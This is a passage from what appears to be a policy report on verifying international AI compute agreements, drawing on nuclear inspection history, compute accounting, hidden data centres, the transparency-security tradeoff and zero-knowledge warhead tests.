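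Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the places on the list, or a random sample of them. They cannot sample places that the prover left off, so checking completeness requires a search, and they need some idea of what they are looking for and where it might be. The IAEA concentrated on correctness until the 1991 Gulf War exposed how much it had missed.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the declared material, mostly fuel for research reactors, and found it all accounted for. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly enriching uranium for weapons, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter. The secret programme relied heavily on calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large magnets. The United States had used calutrons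 to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb but later abandoned them as inefficient, so few Western analysts were looking for them.

After the war, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear programme and let inspectors destroy or remove anything it could use for weapons. Iraq at first denied having an enrichment programme. In June 1991 inspectors near Falluja photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July. In September another team found documents on the design of a bomb, and Iraqi forces held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to return the documents.

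Weighing the reactor fuel more carefully would not have uncovered the calutrons. The IAEA's Board responded in 1992 by reaffirming that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared places, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must describe its uranium mines, every building on its nuclear sites, and its fuel-cycle research and manufacturing, even where no nuclear material is present. It must therefore declare a workshop that makes centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces for microscopic particles of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away.

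Although the protocol does not let inspectors search a whole country, it gives them more chances to detect a false account by increasing the number of things a secret programme has to hide. An AI agreement could do something similar by requiring states to declare their purchases of cooling equipment, high-speed network switches and large electrical transformers as well as their chips.

### South Africa opens its records

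South Africa built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme, and the country dismantled the weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That autumn it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material, but de Klerk did not publicly admit to the weapons until March 1993.

The inspectors had to establish whether the highly enriched uranium in the inventory was all that South Africa had ever made. Searching the country was unlikely to work, because a few bombs' worth would fit into a small storeroom, so they used the enrichment plant's operating records to calculate how much it could have produced over its lifetime and compared the result with the inventory. The figures did not match at first, but further study of the plant's history and waste brought them closer together. The government let the inspectors interview people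 who had worked on the programme and visit places that were not on the list. It also let them watch workers disable two shafts that had been drilled in the Kalahari desert for nuclear tests.

The IAEA found no sign that the inventory was incomplete. Even so, it took until 2010 to reach its broadest conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. South Africa had destroyed many of its weapon design documents before the admission, so the inspectors had to rely partly on what people told them.

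South Africa is the most encouraging of the nuclear cases, and also the one in which the prover most wanted the verifier to succeed. The old records mattered because engineers had written them for their own use, years before anyone planned to show them to an inspector. It would have been very hard to forge a decade of daily entries that agreed with one another and with the waste still on the site.

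### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Iraq had handled its chemical and biological weapons differently. In 1991 it secretly destroyed large numbers of them with no inspectors present, and it kept poor records. It then obstructed inspections for years, partly because it feared what else the inspectors would learn, and the inspectors left in 1998.

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply and demanded a complete declaration. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, found little in them to settle the open questions. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it in 1991, but could not document the destruction convincingly. An air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Blix warned the Council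 against concluding that weapons existed merely because Iraq could not account for them, but he could not rule out that they did.

His teams carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no stockpile. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, which would have needed large plants and specialised equipment. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. The American-led team that then searched the country found some old chemical munitions but no militarily significant stockpile, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

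Iraq's claim that it had no stockpile was essentially true, but Iraq had no way to prove it. The inspections could not persuade governments that were already sure a stockpile existed. Suppose the inspectors had an 80 per cent chance of finding a stockpile if there was one. A government that began with a 20 per cent suspicion should have lowered it to about 5 per cent after the search found nothing. One that began 95 per cent certain should still have been 79 per cent certain. Much of the governments' certainty came from secret intelligence, some of it from informants who had invented their stories. Checking those informants more closely might have done more to prevent the mistake than many more inspections.

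### Four claims about a state's use of AI

For AI, Baker and colleagues break the verifier's task into checking four claims about large-scale chip use, which they define as thousands of chips working for months. If all four are true, the state cannot have used chips on that scale to break the rules.

| Claim to verify | A violation it would exclude | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The declared models and outputs came from the declared workloads | A state reports a small training run for a model that needed a much larger one | Whether the declaration is correct |
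| The declared models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires | A state openly releases a model that fails a required safety test | Whether the declared activity is allowed |
| Known data centres did no other large-scale work | A declared data centre trains a secret model between its declared jobs | Whether the declaration of workloads is complete |
| The state has no hidden data centres or large scattered groups of chips | A state trains a model in a disguised warehouse | Whether the declaration of chips is complete |

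Iraq's reactor fuel would have passed the first of these checks, but its calutrons fell under the last. Even with better technology, a verifier that puts its effort into proving that declared models are genuine may repeat the IAEA's mistake of missing what was not declared.

The doubts also add up. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might accept 90 per cent confidence in a claim. If it is 90 per cent confident of each of the four claims and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 66 per cent confident of them all. A state could also spread a violation across the gaps, for instance by doing half of a forbidden training run on declared chips and half on hidden ones, so that neither half is large enough to count. To allow for this, the researchers suggest a buffer, in which the verifier could look for violations half as large as the one it is worried about.

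Some agreements do not require all four checks. If a state promises only to train a particular model on approved data, the verifier can examine that model and ignore the rest of the country. A cap or a ban requires all four, because the state is claiming that it has done nothing prohibited anywhere.

### How much outsiders can find

The research group Epoch AI has searched for the world's AI data centres using permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the group has identified the buildings that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A determined search could find more, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, and an intelligence agency could also use informants and intercepted messages. But the other 85 per cent of the chips are at unconfirmed addresses, so a verifier would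 have a lot of work to do before it could say that nothing was missing.

Finding owners is easier, and Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78 per cent, to a particular company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which leaves room for hidden facilities. Most of those chips may be in legitimate hands, so this is not an estimate of smuggling. Knowing who bought a chip also doesn't establish who has it now or where it is, because the buyer can resell it or ship it abroad.

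Small sites are the main difficulty. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. Some are so obscure that no news report or database mentions them.

Outsiders can see a data center without knowing how many chips it holds or who uses them. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that one complex in Nebraska holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips and has 237 megawatts of power for its computers, but its identification of Google DeepMind as the user is speculative. Such estimates rely partly on the size and number of cooling fans, and TechSpot reports that they can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. An error that large would put the Omaha figure anywhere from about 100,000 to 400,000 chips, although Epoch AI also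 uses regulatory filings and data on chip supplies, which should narrow the range.

A state that wanted to hide a large cluster might put it on the sea floor. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers this for 100,000 H100s, which would need 150 to 200 megawatts. A submarine cable could easily carry that much power, and the water would help with cooling. Heat sensors would probably miss the site except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would do slightly better but might not reveal whose equipment was making the noise.

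The builders would be much easier to spot. They would need steel pressure vessels, which only a few known shipyards can make. They would also need some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, whose movements other states can track. Repairs would also be a constant problem. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and some common faults require a technician to unplug a part by hand. Teague and colleagues judge that a cheat would be more likely to choose an underground site or a building disguised as a factory.

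### A compute account

A verifier can ask whether a state has enough spare chips for a forbidden training run, instead of searching everywhere for the run itself. Harack and colleagues point out that a state has a finite amount of compute, so the more of it the verifier can trace to permitted work, the less can be left for anything else.

In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, each data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. The verifier checks the register, for example by re-running some of the declared workloads, and then works out whether enough chip-hours remain for a violation:

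*unexplained compute = (number of chips × useful operations per second × seconds) − compute used by verified workloads*

The method's weakness is that a small percentage error in a large total can be a large amount of compute. If a state has 1,000,000 chips and the verifier's count is uncertain by 5 per cent, 50,000 chips might be missing from the account, even if all the others are accounted for perfectly. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, the practical speed of an H100, the missing chips could together perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

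Whether this matters depends on the rule. The next table compares it with three of the caps that researchers have proposed.

| Cap on one training run (operations) | Time for 50,000 hidden chips to reach it | Hidden chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Share of the 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 14 hours | about 320 | 0.03% |
| 10^25 | 6 days | about 3,200 | 0.3% |
| 10^27 | 19 months | about 320,000 | 32% |

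A count accurate to within 5 per cent would be good enough for the highest cap over 90 days, but about 16 times too loose for a cap of 10^25 and more than 150 times too loose for the lowest. Nuclear accountants have the same problem at large plants, but chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them one by one.

The account also has to cover how much computing the known chips did. If a state says that its chips averaged 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and the verifier believes that they could have managed 4 × 10^14, a quarter of their capacity is unexplained. In the example, that would equal the capacity of 250,000 chips, five times the error in the count. The state may be hiding a second workload, or it may have written slow software. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers still have to work out how to predict how efficiently a given job should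 run and how much electricity it should use.

The account cannot rule out up to 1.6 × 10^26 operations, but this is not evidence that anyone performed them. A cheating state would still have to house the 50,000 chips and supply them with 50 to 75 megawatts. A single building holding them all would be well above the 10-megawatt threshold at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Spreading them across 50 buildings would keep each one below the threshold, but the state would have to connect the sites and accept some loss of speed. Harack and colleagues plan on the pessimistic assumption that this loss will be small.

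### What narrows the gap

Counting the chips early would help most. If manufacturers and inspectors track every new chip from the factory, a state can hide only chips that it already had when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden capacity to be needed mainly at the start. MIRI, a Californian institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, proposes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that the parties locate and begin tracking a very large share of existing chips on the day an agreement takes effect. This method suits a strict agreement such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs.

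Sales records could make the count more accurate. The manufacturer knows how many chips it shipped, and the prover cannot easily alter a foreign company's books. This check would be weaker for a state that makes its own chips, because the factory might also conceal some of its output. Harack and colleagues think limited resources would partly constrain such cheating, since money and engineers committed to the known factories are not available for a secret one.

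People are a source of evidence that does not depend on counting. A training run spread over a great many sites would need technicians to set up and repair the machines, and MIRI argues that a state could never be sure that none of them would report it. If 200 people know about the hidden chips and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of talking, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. A government would choose loyal staff and threaten them, so the true chance could be much lower. Challenge inspections could follow up a tip or go to places chosen at random.

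These methods work less well when a violation needs less compute. Of the tasks that Koopmanschap and Barten examine, finding hidden capacity is the first to become unmanageable, because a smaller site is harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings and employs fewer people who might talk. Negotiators can set a cap high enough for the count to support, which allows larger runs than they would like, or pay for a better count that supports a lower cap.

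An honest state can also damage its own case. Chips break and go out of date, and a state with a million of them might scrap 50,000 in a year. If it did so without inspectors present and lost the paperwork, that alone would create the entire gap in the example, and the state would be no better able than Iraq was to prove that the missing items no longer existed. To avoid this, the parties could record every chip's serial number and have inspectors watch the owner destroy each chip it scraps.

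## What a proof gives away: compliance against secrecy

A state could settle most doubts about its compliance by letting foreign inspectors go anywhere and read anything. States almost never offer this, even when they are complying, because the inspectors would also learn things unrelated to the agreement. Inspectors who count missiles learn where the missiles are, and records of how much a data centre computed may also show how its owner trains models. Political scientists call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the information that proves compliance can also expose the prover to harm.

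### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. They begin with a puzzle. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, although rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreement. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other would cheat in secret. But a state can choose how visible its weapons programmes are, and if it let in enough inspectors, its rival would notice any cheating at once. What needs explaining is why states refuse the inspections. The answer has six steps:

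1. A state keeps an agreement only if it expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. This requires some minimum chance of detection.
2. If the verifier's satellites and spies already provide that chance, the two sides can agree without inspections.
3. If they do not, the prover has to open itself to inspection.
4. The inspectors may also see things that would help the verifier in a war or an arms race, such as targets and weaknesses.
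5. If they see enough, the verifier will do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The prover therefore accepts inspection only up to some maximum.
6. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no amount of inspection satisfies both sides, and they make no agreement.

The minimum depends partly on how quickly the prover could arm. In the model behind the argument, a state pays *k* for an attempt to build a weapon, which succeeds within one period with probability *λ* and leaves the state better off by *G*. The agreement saves the two sides *S* between them, and the verifier can offer the prover up to that amount for complying. Let *τ* be the probability that the verifier detects a failed attempt, and *δ* the present value of one unit of benefit in the next period. If no inspectors are present, an agreement is possible when:

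*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If *G* is 6, *S* is 1.5, *k* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.9, the verifier must detect about 25 per cent of failed attempts when an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, and about 66 per cent when the chance is 20 per cent.

The maximum number of inspections a state can accept depends on what else the inspectors see. Suppose a state will cheat unless it faces a 50 per cent chance of detection each year, and each inspection has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a violation. The verifier then needs at least seven inspections a year. Each inspection also reveals the positions of some of the state's 100 mobile missile launchers, and the verifier would be tempted to attack if it knew where more than 30 were. If an inspection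 reveals three launchers, the state can safely allow ten inspections, so any number from seven to ten works. If an inspection reveals five, the state can allow only six, and no agreement is possible. Satellites that alone gave a 30 per cent chance of detection would make an agreement possible again, because four inspections would then be enough.

In the model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections gave nothing away, however tempting it was to cheat. The model also implies that secrecy is weak evidence of guilt. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that without an agreement, a state stays closed even when everybody knows it is arming, because openness would weaken its position in a conflict.

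The historical evidence comes from the great powers between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq after the Gulf War. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some stocks of war materials had fallen dangerously low, and it considered the shortage acceptable only while other countries did not know about it. Britain had promised to defend France, and ministers feared that inspectors would show France how little the promise was worth. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The two sides agreed on the INF Treaty after replacing that proposal with narrower checks, such as those at the factory gate in Votkinsk.

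These cases show that governments worried about the tradeoff, but they do not establish how often it was decisive. The rivalries that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending the tradeoff caused.

A more basic objection is that some rivals do not want an agreement. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, contends that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to stabilise. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* likewise puts willingness to make a deal before the technical problem of sharing information. Coe and Vaynman can reply that even an ambitious state would rather get what it wants without paying for an arms race, so its rival could offer it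 concessions to stop arming. This is plausible when the state hopes to gain a slightly better settlement, but much less so if it expects a lead in AI to make it permanently dominant, because no rival could credibly offer anything of equal value.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the most visible obstacle to a ban on all nuclear tests was a difference of four inspections a year. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors. In November 1961 the Soviet Union had withdrawn its consent to any inspections, saying that the West wanted them only to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three a year.

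The American figure had started as a rule of thumb. Dean (1963), the chief American negotiator, explains in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that Washington had wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists estimated no more than 60 such events a year in the Soviet Union, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and 100 events would have given 20. Research on detection then allowed Dean to speak of eight to ten, and by February Washington was asking for seven. He thought that two or three would amount to one in practice, because a government would always want to keep one in reserve and would argue over whether to use the others.

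Khrushchev thought inspections were unnecessary and said he had offered a few only to get an agreement. To ease the fear of spying, President Kennedy offered in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) to accept any reasonable precautions while inspectors travelled to a site, provided they could confirm that they had reached the right place. He admitted that a suspicious tremor might occur near a sensitive military installation, but thought the two sides could find an arrangement for that.

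Fear of espionage explains Moscow's dislike of inspections better than it explains the gap between three inspections and seven. Four more escorted trips would probably have revealed little that the first three did not. The gap did not make a large technical difference either. With 60 unexplained events a year, three inspections would have covered 5 per cent of them and seven about 12 per cent, although inspectors would have picked the most suspicious events. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the difference "should not be impossible to resolve" (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

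They did not resolve it. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that by July the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, judged that Khrushchev was ready for a ban limited to three environments. The treaty signed in August covered the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where each side could rely on its own instruments to detect tests, and left underground testing legal. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument well, even if the haggling over numbers had more to do with domestic politics.

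### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

Iraq had stronger grounds for fear. During the 1990s, the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him while UN inspectors searched the country for weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

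The sites most worth inspecting were often those Saddam relied on for his safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but an inspector who walked through one could also learn how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

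American officials mostly read the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Suppose they began 50 per cent sure that Iraq had some, and expected it to obstruct 90 per cent of visits if it did and 10 per cent if it did not. An obstructed visit should then have made them 90 per cent sure. But if an Iraq without weapons would have obstructed 80 per cent of visits because it feared a coup, an obstructed visit should have made them only 53 per cent sure. An AI agreement that treated every refusal as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest it might, would need to give an honest state a safe way to comply.

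Other scholars of the Iraq war doubt that any inspections could have proved that Iraq had no weapons. Coe and Vaynman answer that the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion did establish this, at modest cost. That team had full access to a country whose government had fallen, so its success shows what such access can achieve and also why Saddam would not grant it. Coe and Vaynman also claim that there would have been no war without the tradeoff, which assumes that Washington mainly wanted to end the weapons programmes. If it wanted Saddam gone anyway, perfect inspections might have changed little.

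A neutral inspectorate that reports only whether the prover complied would, in principle, avoid the tradeoff between demonstrating compliance and keeping secrets. Such neutrality is hard to ensure. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, but one member state's intelligence service still used them to spy.

### Managed access and information barriers

Managed access lets inspectors into a sensitive place under rules that limit what they learn there. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals the convention lists. If a site has many buildings, the host can ask the inspectors to pick only a certain number to enter. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern by other means.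 Protecting secrets this way takes preparation, and in 1990 the Pentagon set up a programme to help defence contractors do so during missile inspections. It later extended the programme to its own sites and to other treaties.

Covers are useful when the secret and the evidence are in different places. In a nuclear warhead they are the same, because the materials and shapes that show it is genuine also reveal how to build it. Past treaties mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would have to face it, since a state could hand over fakes and keep the real ones.

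An information barrier is a device that measures the secret properties of an object and displays only whether it passed or failed, for example with a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, describe two kinds of test it could run. An attribute test checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. The host knows the thresholds, so it knows which fakes would pass. A template test compares the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, so it is harder to fool.

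With either test, both sides have to trust the same device. The host must be sure that it does not secretly record or transmit the measurements, and the inspector that it does not show green for a fake. Whichever side builds the device, the other has reason to suspect it. Building it jointly does not remove the suspicion, because the device usually stays with the host between inspections. Examining it may not help either, since a modern chip has millions of parts too small for X-rays to show.

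*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that uses no chips. Its circuit has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each big enough to examine individually. Only 15 of them ever carry the sensitive signal. The device sends neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive within two agreed time windows. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons that would arrive in one window and few of those in the other, so the ratio of the counts shows whether the right material is there.

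In a trial at an American national laboratory, the ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine warhead part, and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium. The difference was six times the statistical error. The host can also keep the counts from revealing how much uranium the object contains by placing a foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, as in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*.

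The researchers have not yet tested the circuit on fakes with the right material in the wrong shape, or worked out how to check the detector, cables and power supply around it. To check the equipment as a whole, they suggest that the inspectors supply several identical copies and the host take apart all but two. If the inspectors had rigged two of ten copies, the chance that the host would leave exactly those two intact is one in 45, though a single rigged copy would be left intact one time in five. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* adds protection for the inspectors, who would make detectors with a complex optical structure and record how each one responds to laser light from various angles, so that they could recognize a substitute by its different response.

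### The zero-knowledge warhead test

Glaser, Barak and Goldston adapted the zero-knowledge proof to physical objects, proposing a test in which no device measures the secret. In their illustration, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to show Bob that both hold the same number without revealing it. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks that the buckets match in nine of the pairs. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob cannot tell what that number was.

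The version in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) replaces the buckets with detectors that contain tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike. They have no electronics to tamper with. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out how an inspection could work:

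1. The two sides accept one warhead as the reference, for example one that the inspectors picked from a deployed missile. They also agree on a bubble count, *N*.
2. The host preloads several sets of detectors with bubbles, out of the inspectors' sight. Each detector gets *N* minus the number that a genuine warhead would let through at that position.
3. The inspectors choose the angle from which to examine the warheads. They then decide at random which set of detectors goes behind the reference and which behind each of the others.
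4. A neutron source irradiates each warhead for long enough to produce *N* bubbles if nothing were in the way.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. Behind a genuine warhead, every detector shows about *N*.
6. The inspectors choose some of the detectors and test them again to make sure that they work.

Suppose *N* is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to produce 600 bubbles at one position. The host preloads 400, so the total comes to about 1,000. A fake that let through enough for 700 would bring the total to 1,100, well outside the normal random variation of about 32. A successful test produces a flat image, the same as if there had been no warhead, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design.

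The random choice in step 3 stops the host from preparing a false preload to suit a fake. With one reference and one fake, the false preload has an even chance of being placed behind the wrong object. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. The inspectors' odds in a single round improve with more warheads. If the host presents nine fakes beside one genuine reference, the honest preload has a one in ten chance of going to the reference. If the test also misses 10 per cent of mismatches, the host's chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent.

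Philippe and colleagues tried the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes under a cover, using seven detectors and adding up ten exposures to reach an *N* of 1,191. A matching pattern gave a flat result. The test clearly identified three fakes: a mirror image of the pattern, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. A fourth fake, with aluminium in place of one steel cube, was harder to detect because a genuine object would produce a result at least that unusual 1.3 per cent of the time. Inspectors who rejected only results with a probability below 1 per cent would have accepted this fake. A 5 per cent limit would have caught it, but would also have rejected one genuine object in 20. More neutrons or repeated tests would reduce both errors.

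Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They praise the inspectors' last-minute choice, which they think could help with other kinds of detector too. But they warn that any result that is not flat reveals part of the preload, and therefore part of the design, so even an honest host has to worry about accidents. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would show the whole preload. A slight misalignment could also leak information gradually over many tests.

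The weakest point is the reference warhead. The test shows only that objects match, and Marleau and colleagues note that they could all match an empty container. The usual proposal is for inspectors to visit a missile base unannounced and pick a weapon at random, on the reasoning that a state would not put fakes on missiles it relies on for deterrence. Both sides would then have to guard that warhead, because the inspectors need it at every later test. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), which reports a test of a different template method, calls the problem open because a full solution requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of another's warheads under an arms control agreement.

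### What AI inspectors might learn

An AI developer and its government have several kinds of secret, and different checks threaten each.

| Secret | Check that could expose it | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Re-running training or testing the model | Copy the model and use it |
| Algorithms and training methods | Examining code and records of workloads | Train better models on its own chips |
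| Customer data | Examining what users asked a model to do | Read the secrets of people and companies outside the agreement |
| Military and intelligence uses | Asking what a cluster ran, and for whom | Learn what the armed forces are preparing |
| Locations of chips | Listing every data centre | Choose targets for sabotage or attack |

Stolen weights are ready to use, unlike a stolen warhead design, but they are large. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte. A faulty verification device that could send only 1,000 bits a second would need about 250 years to leak them, but it could leak a page describing a new training method in about 16 seconds. Limiting how much information leaves a data centre therefore protects weights much better than it protects ideas.

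Civilian and military work may also share the same machines. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how dual-use technology affects the prospects for arms control. Daley applies their work to computing clusters, which are large and visible, like missile silos, but deeply involved in ordinary business, like biotechnology. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, a verifier might ask about chip stocks, network traffic and how busy the machines were. The answers could also reveal how fast a state could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security.

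Some of these secrets can stay hidden while a verifier checks compliance, but if the agreement requires a complete list of data centres, that list would reveal where the chips are. States have accepted similar disclosure before, when New START obliged the United States and Russia to tell each other where their missiles were based. A state that relied on secrecy to protect its data centres from attack would find such disclosure harder to accept.

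### Does better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increases the fear of spying. AI could speed up the cycle. A series of harmless-looking compliance reports might reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. The prover also has to consider what a future system could extract from data the verifier has kept.

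Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They accept that the tradeoff is the central political challenge for some AI agreements, but they think a check that reveals only the relevant fact faces little or no tradeoff, and that checks on computation can protect every party's secrets. If they are right, Coe and Vaynman's model is encouraging, because it implies that an agreement is always possible when inspections reveal only whether a state is complying.

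Yes-or-no answers can still reveal a lot if the verifier chooses the questions as it goes. If it may ask only whether any training run exceeded 10^25 operations, it learns from an honest "no" only that the prover complied. But if it may choose a new threshold each time, ten questions can narrow the size of the largest run to one part in 1,024 of the possible range. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance, as Kowitt and colleagues propose doing with the time windows for counting neutrons. Daley wants similar protections, which he calls "filterability": tests of how much a system leaks under repeated questions, limits on how long the verifier keeps data, and records that let the prover check how the verifier handled the data.

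Daley's cycle is a real danger but not inevitable, because better analysis can also reduce the access a verifier needs. In the test-ban talks, improvements in detection helped the United States cut its request from as many as 20 inspections to seven. In the INF negotiations, a narrower check made agreement easier. AI could turn out differently, because records of computation may reveal much more than seismic records, which show little besides earthquakes and explosions. Daley does not estimate which effect would be larger, and nobody has yet measured this for a working data centre. The evidence he cites on reducing leakage covers six limited verification tasks, none of which involves a state trying to defeat the system.

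The optimistic view is strongest for declared machines, where both sides know what they want to check and can design a narrow test for it. Even there, they would have to trust the equipment, and a single H100 has 80 billion transistors, whereas the warhead barrier has about 500 components. The view is weaker for undeclared sites. To show that a bunker contains no AI chips, a state has to let someone look inside, and the bunker may hold other secrets. Managed access lets the state cover some of them, but a verifier that already suspects the bunker will also suspect that the covers hide chips.

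Daley suggests that before anyone negotiates a treaty, governments, laboratories and chip makers start testing what candidate systems can detect and what they leak. Scientists from rival states spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, which could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

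## How an AI prover could show compliance without handing over its secrets

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is calculating. The computer's records would reveal far more, but a state that depends on its AI secrets will not let a rival read them. Harack and colleagues call the ideal solution "verifiable confidential computing", which would let the prover show that all its computation had followed the rules without revealing to anyone else what it had computed.

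No existing system achieves this, but researchers have designed approximations. Harack and colleagues published one in 2025, and Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft from MIRI, describes another. Both designs follow roughly the same six steps. Suppose a state has promised that a certain data centre will answer users' requests only with models on an approved list, but wants to keep the models, requests and answers secret.

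### Step 1: Both sides inspect the data centre

The prover opens the building to inspectors, who compare the machines and cables with the declared plan. Afterwards, cameras and other sensors watch for tampering, and guards check everyone and everything that goes in or out. The sensors can show that someone has opened a cabinet, but not what the chips inside are calculating.

The verifier sees only hardware at this stage. Harack and colleagues think this reveals little, because an inspector learns no secrets by walking past AI chips. They advise states to keep AI data centres away from weapons and other equipment that an inspector should not see. In Cankaya's design, inspectors only have to establish that the machines form closed groups, and that each group can communicate with the outside only through cables the verifier knows about. They do not have to examine the inside of the chips. A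 group that answers users' requests might contain a few hundred chips. The later steps depend on this inspection, because a recording device would miss any data that went around it.

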